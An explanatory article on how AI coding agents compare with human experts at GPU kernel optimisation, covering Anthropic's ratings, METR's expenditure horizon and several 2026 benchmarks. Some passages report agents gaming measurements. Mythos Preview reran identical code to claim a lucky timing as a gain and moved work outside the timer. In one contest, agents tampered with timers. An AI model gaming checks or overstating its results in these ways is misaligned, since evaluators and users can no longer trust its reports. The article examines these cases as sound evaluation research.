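Between the first hour and the eighth, the expert makes the kernel 50 times as fast. Over the next 32 hours, the expert makes it only 1.5 times as fast as it was at hour eight, which saves 2 milliseconds. This pattern is plausible, and Anthropic saw something similar on its language-model training task, where Opus 5 averaged a 69× speedup starting from the original code but 14× starting from code that an expert had already optimized.

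The flat end of the scale makes the ratings very sensitive, however. Anthropic gives no rule for speedups between its three points, but a smooth curve through the last two is roughly

$$\text{hours} \approx 8 \left(\frac{\text{speedup}}{200}\right)^{4}$$

On this curve, making a kernel 10% faster raises its rating by 46%. On a similar curve between 1 hour and 8 hours, the same improvement would raise the rating by only 5%. Opus 4.5's 252× speedup corresponds to about 20 hours on the first curve, while a straight line between the two points would give about 25.

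With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best kernel was 5% short of the speed that Anthropic rates as a day of expert work. With the experimental scaffold, its best kernel was 2.2 times as fast as the first and passed the mark for a full week. At $150 an hour, the first result is worth less than $1,200 of expert work and the second more than $6,000. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the score more than the model was. That may be right, but the card doesn't describe the experimental scaffold or say what it cost to run, so some of the gain could have come from a bigger budget.

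The hours are also only estimates, and Anthropic gives no range for them. If experts could reach 450× in 40 hours, every model in the table would fall below 40 hours. An error that large is quite possible, because two good engineers given a week each could easily produce kernels whose speeds differ by half.

Another complication is that Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. The model's average speedup on the kernel task was above 100×, which would take an expert five or six hours on a smooth curve through the first two points. The expert estimate presumably describes one person's single attempt. If each run took an hour, the model would have used 30 hours to produce a kernel rated at just under 8 expert hours. Anthropic doesn't report how long the runs took, so nobody outside the company can compare the model with an expert given equal time.

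Maximum scores are also unreliable for ranking models. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, although Anthropic considered it the better model almost everywhere else. Anthropic later found a bug that had limited how much text Opus 4.6 could work with at once, reran its tests, and still listed the model's speedup as 190×. One unusually good run by Opus 4.5 could explain why it scored higher. Anthropic also noticed that Opus 4.6 tended to keep working after finding a good solution and introduce bugs late in its runs, which could explain the difference too.

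A 40-hour rating measures the quality of one kernel on a problem with a clear score, not the ability to do a week's work. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, they listed managing ambiguous, week-long tasks among its main weaknesses, even though its kernel had far exceeded the 40-hour mark.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a version of the crossover point measured in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem.

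METR measures in dollars because an AI company choosing between agents and engineers would pay for either one. Its older measure, the time horizon, doesn't fully specify how much compute an agent may use or how many times it may check its score. This gap was minor when agents stopped improving long before they had cost as much as a person, but it matters more now that some keep improving at budgets comparable to an engineer's wages.

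To find the horizon, METR needs one curve for the agent and one for people. In the example below, *c* is the budget in dollars and the results are percentage improvements in speed. The person gains 1% for every $2,500. The agent is quicker at first but can never gain more than 1.2%:

$$\text{person: } \frac{c}{2500} \qquad \text{agent: } 1.2\,(1 - e^{-c/1000})$$

| Budget | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
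| $500 | 0.47% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 0.76% | 0.40% |
| $2,000 | 1.04% | 0.80% |
| $2,800 | 1.13% | 1.12% |
| $5,000 | 1.19% | 2.00% |
| $10,000 | 1.20% | 4.00% |

The curves cross near $2,800, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. As in the apple-picking example, it is cheaper to switch to the person before the curves cross, here after spending about $1,100 on the agent. By then the agent has gained 0.8%, which would have cost $2,000 in human work, so the company saves about $900 by starting with the agent and then switching. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but harder to estimate and explain.

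In the same example, a scaffold that halved the cost of every improvement would move the crossover only from $2,800 to about $3,000, because the agent would still be stuck at 1.2%. A scaffold that let the agent find twice as many improvements would move the crossover to about $6,000. An experimental scaffold seems to have helped Opus 4.6 find more improvements on Anthropic's kernel task, since it more than doubled the best speedup.

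### The NanoGPT runs

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The speedrun is the closest measured case to kernel work, but contestants are not limited to writing kernels. They can write a new Triton kernel, which METR treated as an example of work that takes around 20 hours, or change the model's design or how quickly it learns. Testing a change properly also takes many training runs because training times vary.

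METR estimated the human effort from past records rather than by having people compete with the agents. It asked two frequent contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and improved the speed by 9.8% in total, or around 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. Its estimates for the six known records were about a third too low. For one, it estimated 7 hours when the contributor had spent 40, mostly on reading and experiments that left few traces in the code. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1%.

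The true figure could be much higher, because METR left out most of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. One of them put this at about 500 hours over a year. METR also left out what people paid for GPUs, although it counted the agents' GPU costs. That probably matters less, because the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing over 25 records, or around $300 a record, compared with about $3,600 a record for labor.

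The cost also depends on how much easy work is left. The first 18 records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly applying techniques others had already invented. A kernel that still lacked standard optimizations would be similarly cheap for an engineer to improve, so METR's $2,500 can't be applied directly to kernels.

METR started six agents from a training-time record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. In earlier runs from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 had openly applied improvements it remembered from later records, which made it look more inventive than it was. None of the models showed any knowledge of records set after the March one.

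GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress and had expenditure horizons of $0. The other four had horizons of at least $600, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest at $3,300. METR judged that Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have improved it by 4%. People had put roughly $250,000 worth of work into the contest by then, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to it.

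These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the cost in its row gives Opus 4.8 an improvement at the crossover of 0.12% in the first row, 1.3% in the second and 1.4% in the third. This only partly supports METR's argument that the improvement should be fairly stable even when the dollar figure isn't. If human work is cheap, people overtake the agent while it is still making most of its progress. The ranking of the two models also reverses in the first row.

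Some of the agents' improvements were of little use outside the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost $2,250 and $1,250 to get from a person. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which it found by examining how long each training step took, much as a performance engineer would.

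Newer models probably do better. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a budget-limited version of the speedrun before the model's release in September 2026. According to Anthropic, METR found it markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but thought that Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks. The published findings don't include an expenditure horizon.

### When the curves don't cross

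An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent starts ahead and the person later catches up. In the example, the agent at first gains 1% for about every $830. If a person could do the same for $500, the agent would be behind from the start and its horizon would be $0.

At the other extreme, an agent that kept gaining 1% for every $1,000 would never fall behind a person who needed $2,500 for the same gain. It would have no horizon, and METR suggests describing such an agent by its cost per 1%, as for people. METR says that if agents did this across all the main parts of AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

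On a kernel, the curves could stop crossing much sooner, because the hardware sets a minimum running time. A B200, for example, needs at least 1 millisecond to compute a prefix sum of a billion numbers. If an agent reached this minimum for $200, a person could only match it, probably at a higher cost. Such a result would be weak evidence about kernels that are still far from their minimum, or about research with no such limit.

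### Lucky measurements

The same code takes a slightly different time on every run, so anyone who times it often enough and keeps the best result will record an improvement that doesn't exist. If the timings follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations faster than the average run, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations faster.

Mythos Preview exploited random variation in timings when an Anthropic employee asked it to speed up some code. At the end, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, an apparent gain of 1.4% without any change to the code. Anthropic estimated that the result was about two standard deviations from normal. In 100 reruns, the chance of getting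 at least one timing that far below average is about 90%.

Running an agent 30 times produces different kernels, some of which really are faster, while reporting the best of 30 timings of one kernel only makes it look faster than it is. The two effects mix in practice, because a tester who picks the fastest of many kernels tends to pick one that is fast and also had a lucky timing.

METR let its agents test their solutions as often as they liked, and told them to explore with a few runs and confirm promising changes with eight. Averaging eight runs cuts the noise to about a third, but picking the fastest of many variants can undo much of that reduction. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If single runs varied by, say, 0.5% and all 650 variants were exactly as fast as the starting code, the best eight-run average would still look about 0.55% faster, which is half of GPT-5.5's real gain.

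METR therefore retested every solution that had seemed to set a new best, along with the top three from every $500 of spending, running each at least 40 more times. The gains recorded for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, and the other models' gains shrank. The new timings were fairer because METR made them after the agents had chosen their solutions, so lucky earlier timings no longer counted.

Luck matters more when the gains are small. METR was looking for improvements of about 1%, which can appear after a few lucky runs. Anthropic's kernel task involves speedups of hundreds of times, and a timing error of 1.4% wouldn't move any model in its table across the 8-hour or 40-hour mark. Cheating is a bigger danger in Anthropic's tests. On the language-model training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured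 little more than looking up the answer. Anthropic excluded runs that failed its checks, and people reviewed every run that produced a top score.

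## 2026: Agents against finished expert kernels, with no shared time limit

In 2026, many new tests of agents on kernels dropped the shared time limit. Agents worked for hours, days or weeks, sometimes in many copies, and researchers compared the agents' kernels with code that experts had finished earlier. These comparisons can show whether agents reach expert quality with a large budget, which METR's KernelBench study couldn't do because it had no human results. They can't show whether agents or experts are faster from the same starting point, because nobody timed the experts.

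A finished kernel gives only one human score, and the hours behind it are usually unknown, as with the secret record on Anthropic's hiring test. Suppose an agent works for a week and beats an expert's kernel. If the expert spent three months on it, it was presumably slower after one week, so the agent leads at that budget. If the expert spent one day, they might have retaken the lead with six more, as experts did with longer budgets in RE-Bench.

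The argument also fails if the agent read the expert's code, because the agent's week of work then builds on the expert's three months. If a thousand agents ran at once during that week, they worked for 19 years in total, so the argument fails when total working time is compared. So whether experts have lost the lead they had in 2024 at long time limits depends on how good the human kernel was, how much effort went into it, and whether the agents could have seen it.

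### A leaderboard with no expert baseline

SOL-ExecBench, a public benchmark from NVIDIA, has 235 problems taken from 124 real models, and it scores kernels on a B200. Each input has a baseline time, *t*<sub>b</sub>, and a "speed of light" time, *t*<sub>sol</sub>, which a perfect kernel would take at the limit of the hardware. A kernel that takes time *t*<sub>k</sub> scores

$$S = \frac{t_b - t_{sol}}{(t_k - t_{sol}) + (t_b - t_{sol})}$$

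A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 4 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds scores 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

Agents wrote the baselines in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA ran the agents in rounds, let each round build on earlier solutions, and kept the fastest result. It also restricted them to PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they couldn't write the low-level code that a performance engineer would.

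On November 11, 2026, an Amazon system ranked first on the three public leaderboards it had entered. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CompoundingKernel* that its kernels averaged a 4.40× speedup over the baselines on 209 problems. Average speedups in this part of the literature are geometric means. The system ran over a thousand copies of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. Its finished kernels had a median length of about 7,000 lines, compared with an average of 500 for the hardest problems in METR's 2025 study, so length has become much less of an obstacle.

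The Amazon system placed first against other teams' entries, and its 4.40× speedup is over PyTorch code, so neither result compares it with experts. On the boards for single and fused operations, the system averaged 4.04× and 3.62×, while a perfect kernel would be about 10× faster than the baseline. Perhaps nobody can reach that limit, but the gap leaves room for an expert's kernel to be more than twice as fast as the system's.

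Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its own multi-agent system on all 235 problems for three weeks and reported an average speedup of 38%. The company wrote that gains like this typically take highly experienced engineers months or years. Agents wrote SOL-ExecBench's baselines, so comparing against them can't confirm that estimate of human effort.

### Why more agents didn't mean more experiments

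Early in Amazon's run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Agents were reserving GPUs while their code compiled on a CPU. At a restart, Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes. The same GPUs then tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

An earlier experiment by Qu and colleagues had a similar result. They compared a language model with a fixed formula for choosing what to try next, giving each 24 hours on each of 38 problems. The language model finished ahead on 35 problems, but it had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After equal numbers of attempts, it led on only 15. They concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does, but they did not test this directly by varying the number of agents.

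The first 2% of the kernels tested brought 81% of the total improvement, but some of the later gains came from designs that performed poorly at first. On one problem, the best kernel was 9.71× faster than the baseline when the system tried a new way to compute attention. The first version of the new design was only 1.52× faster. Two attempts later the search reached 13.97×, and eventually 27.36×, by Amazon's own timing. RE-Bench's agents, which kept returning to their first approach, would probably have missed these gains.

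### Kernels that took experts months

Expert attention kernels are a much harder target. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NVIDIA that tried to beat two of them, FlashAttention-4 and the kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, on the B200. Both had taken months of manual work on this generation of chips. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for seven days without human help, exploring over 500 ideas and saving 40 versions.

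On causal attention, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, the agent's kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, the differences on shorter texts were within measurement noise. The agent then adapted its kernel to a related type of attention in 30 minutes, and the adapted kernel was also faster than both.

A year earlier, METR's agents had failed even to adapt FlashAttention 2. But the NVIDIA agent had FlashAttention-4's source code among its reference materials, so its week of work built on months of work by experts. The result shows that an agent can improve some of the best human code, but not that it could have written equally good code without access to it.

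In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told agents never to look at the reference implementation. An agent could run and time the reference kernel but had to write its own from scratch, with the goal of making it at least 1.2× as fast. The instructions gave advice on checking accuracy but none on writing kernels. The agents, which mostly used Claude Fable 5.1, beat human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with speedups of 1.14× to 2.34×. They lost narrowly on one operation and clearly on FlashAttention-4's forward pass, where the speedup was 0.77×. The kernel from *AVO* reached 1.18× on the same operation. The *AVO* agent's access to the source code may explain much of that gap, although that agent also had a different scaffold and a full week.

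Each of these agents worked on one set of input sizes, while a library has to handle many. When a single run had to cover all three sizes in the test of FlashAttention-4's backward pass, the speedup fell from 1.14× to 0.79×. Both versions of the test had a 24-hour limit, so part of the drop may come from having a third as much time per size.

The agents' progress over time also looked different from 2024, when RE-Bench's agents led early and then fell behind. On one problem, a Fable 5.1 agent began at 0.41× the speed of the reference. It abandoned two designs after judging that each was near its limit, passed the reference with a third after 6.2 hours, and finished at 1.32× after 8.9 hours. The reference kernel came from a contest entry written by agents, so this was not a win over an expert, but it shows that an agent can make good use of a whole working day. The choice of model mattered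 a great deal. On the same 12 tests, average speedups were 0.51× with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.67× with Opus 5 and 1.18× with Fable 5.1.

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system built by many of the same researchers. They hid the experts' source code but let the agents time the compiled kernels and examine their machine instructions. In 22 tests against expert libraries, the agents matched or beat the experts 18 times, with an average gain of only 1.6%. But the agents' target was to match the expert kernel, and a run could end once they did, so 1.6% is a poor measure of how much they could have gained. When the system used its own kernel as the next target, its lead on one type of attention grew to about 15% over two more rounds.

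Results were mixed when the agent could not see the machine instructions. On one task, it went from 0.6% ahead of the expert kernel to 10.2% behind, and on another, from 1.5% behind to 16.2% ahead. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain either change.

In a stricter test, an agent could neither read nor run the expert library, FlashMLA. After about 24 hours, its kernel for one complex attention operation was 5.3% faster than FlashMLA's. In a further 24-hour run, the agent could read the first kernel, and the lead grew to 15.5%.

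### Google's eight TPU kernels

Google's MaxKernel system writes kernels for TPUs. On eight kernels for which human-written versions exist, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, report an average speedup of 2.32× for the agents. This is relative to the unoptimized reference code. The human kernels reached 2.02× on the same scale, so the agents' lead over people was about 15%. The detailed results, from the best of five parallel runs on each kernel, give somewhat different averages:

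| Kernel | Human speedup | Agents' speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |
| Average | 2.43× | 2.69× |

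With only eight kernels, one result can change which side has the higher average. Without paged attention, the human average would still be 2.43×, but the agents' would fall to 2.36×. If only ragged paged attention were left out, the agents would average about 2.9× and the humans about 2.2×.

The problems come from *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which had found the human kernels ahead, at 2.08× against 1.60× for the best agent. That agent used Gemini 3 Flash, while MaxKernel used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the human scores also differed between the two papers. On multi-head latent attention, the human kernel ran at 0.94× the speed of the compiler's code in *JAXBench* and at more than four times its speed in *MaxKernel*. The human kernels came from an open library whose engineers had tuned the block sizes by trying a grid of values on the same type of TPU. Even so,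 a hand-tuned kernel can do badly on inputs its engineers didn't have in mind, as did one in *JAXBench* that was tuned for a different pattern of sparse data.

### Faster kernels inside real models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' kernels with those shipped in production software such as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In an earlier version, the best agent reached 0.94× the production baselines, a figure still given on the project page. The current version tests five agents for a total of 6,900 agent-hours. Four of them beat the production kernels by average factors of 1.6× to 6.6×, depending on the agent and task size.

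Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put the new kernels into 11 complete models. Only 22 of 110 attempts ran correctly without changes. Many kernels were incompatible with the compiler or crashed on inputs that the separate tests hadn't covered. After the researchers removed the kernels that failed, overall speedups ranged from 0.96× to 1.25×. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

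Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If the new kernels replace a share *f* of a model's running time and are *s* times as fast, the whole model speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Making kernels five times as fast makes the whole model only 1.19× faster if those kernels account for 20% of its running time. The small gains on language models may also reflect how much work experts have already put into those models' kernels. YOLOv10, an image-recognition model, ran up to 2.2× faster.

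A company that wants cheaper computing should care most about the speed of the whole model. The separate tests also help compare skill at writing kernels, and agents now lead in them. But the human engineers in this comparison had a harder job, because a production kernel has to work with everything around it.

### An engineer's speedup within an hour

KernelQuest gives agents one hour to reach a speedup that an engineer has already achieved. According to Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026), engineers wrote a Triton solution for each of the 100 tasks, and an agent passes if it reaches the speedup certified for that task on the same type of GPU. The agents can't see the engineers' solutions, and the tasks don't overlap with public benchmarks. Turing, which sells training data and benchmarks, doesn't say how long the engineers had.

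Claude Opus 5 passed 67% of its runs, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 26%. GPT-5.6 Sol used only 15 of its 60 minutes on average, compared with 50 for Opus 5, so it might have done better if it had kept going.

Each model tried every task three times. Opus 5 passed 88 tasks at least once and 68 at least twice. If its chance of passing had been 67% on every task, it would have passed about 96 at least once and 75 at least twice. Some tasks were therefore much harder for it than others.

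Turing rejected 565 of the 1,200 runs for breaking a rule or giving wrong answers, including 170 that had measured at or above the engineer's speed. On one attention task, 11 of 12 runs were faster than the target, but only the slowest was valid. Most of the others used lower-precision arithmetic, which the rules forbade.

Passing two-thirds of the time in under an hour would be a remarkable result for Opus 5 if the engineers spent a week on each kernel, but it would put Opus 5 somewhat behind them if they spent 40 minutes.

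### Contests with a shared deadline

Open contests come closer to a fair comparison because every entrant has the same deadline. Oliaro and colleagues report that teams in the 2026 FlashInfer contest, held with the machine learning conference MLSys, had 13 weeks for five kernels. The contest ranked "full-agent" and "agent-assisted" work separately, but neither ranking measured people working without AI.

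SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, took first place in one full-agent ranking and second in the agent-assisted ranking for the same kernel. The team says agents wrote every line of code in all its entries. Its second place in the agent-assisted ranking suggests that a strong entry didn't need human help, though the winner may have had some.

The *JustGoal* experiments used contest kernels as references for three operations. Given up to 24 hours to optimize for one set of input sizes, a Fable 5.1 agent wrote kernels that averaged 1.12× to 1.33× the references' speed. When one run had to handle every size in the official test, the agent reached only 0.64× to 0.74×. The contest teams had far longer, though, and also used agents.

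GPU MODE, an online community with more than 20,000 members, also holds kernel contests. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes people and coding agents competing in a live contest. Some entries tampered with the timer, and others recorded physically impossible speeds. A leaderboard can't show whether people or agents are better until its organizers have removed such entries and established whether a person or an agent wrote each of the rest.

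A shared deadline doesn't account for earlier work either. A team from NVIDIA topped the GPU MODE leaderboard using a library that gives Python programmers access to routines NVIDIA has already optimized for each generation of chip, so engineers had done much of the work before the contest began.

### Unequal effort and the 2024 human lead

The comparisons differ most in what is known about the human side:

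| Study | Human code | Published human effort | What the agents could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *AVO* | FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN | Months | FlashAttention-4's source code |
| Chen and colleagues, *JustGoal* | FlashAttention-4 and other open libraries | Months for FlashAttention-4 | Running times, with the source forbidden |
| Chen and colleagues, *ForgeKernel* | Expert libraries | None given for most | Usually machine instructions |
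| Wang and colleagues | Hand-tuned TPU library | None given | No hand-tuned code in their documents |
| Oliaro and colleagues | Production kernels | None given | Much of it is open source |
| Turing | Engineers' Triton solutions | None given | Only the target |
| Qu and colleagues | None | Not applicable | The web, but no reference kernels |

Even where the agents couldn't open the expert code, their models may have read public versions of it in training.

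The strongest evidence that human experts no longer lead comes from FlashAttention-4's backward pass. On one set of input sizes, the *JustGoal* agent's first correct kernel was about 80% slower than the experts' version. Within four hours, the agent had a faster kernel than theirs, and a check of the full record confirmed that it never read their source code. Since the experts had worked for months, this suggests that the agent would lead under any time limit between four hours and the time they took.

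However, the experts also spent those months on the forward pass, where the agent lost, and on many other input sizes. The experts had to invent methods that were public by the time the agent started. An engineer who knew those methods and had to tune only this one case might beat the agent's kernel in a few days. The plateau that held agents back in 2024 has largely disappeared on problems like this one, but researchers have yet to give an expert and an agent a week each to work on it.
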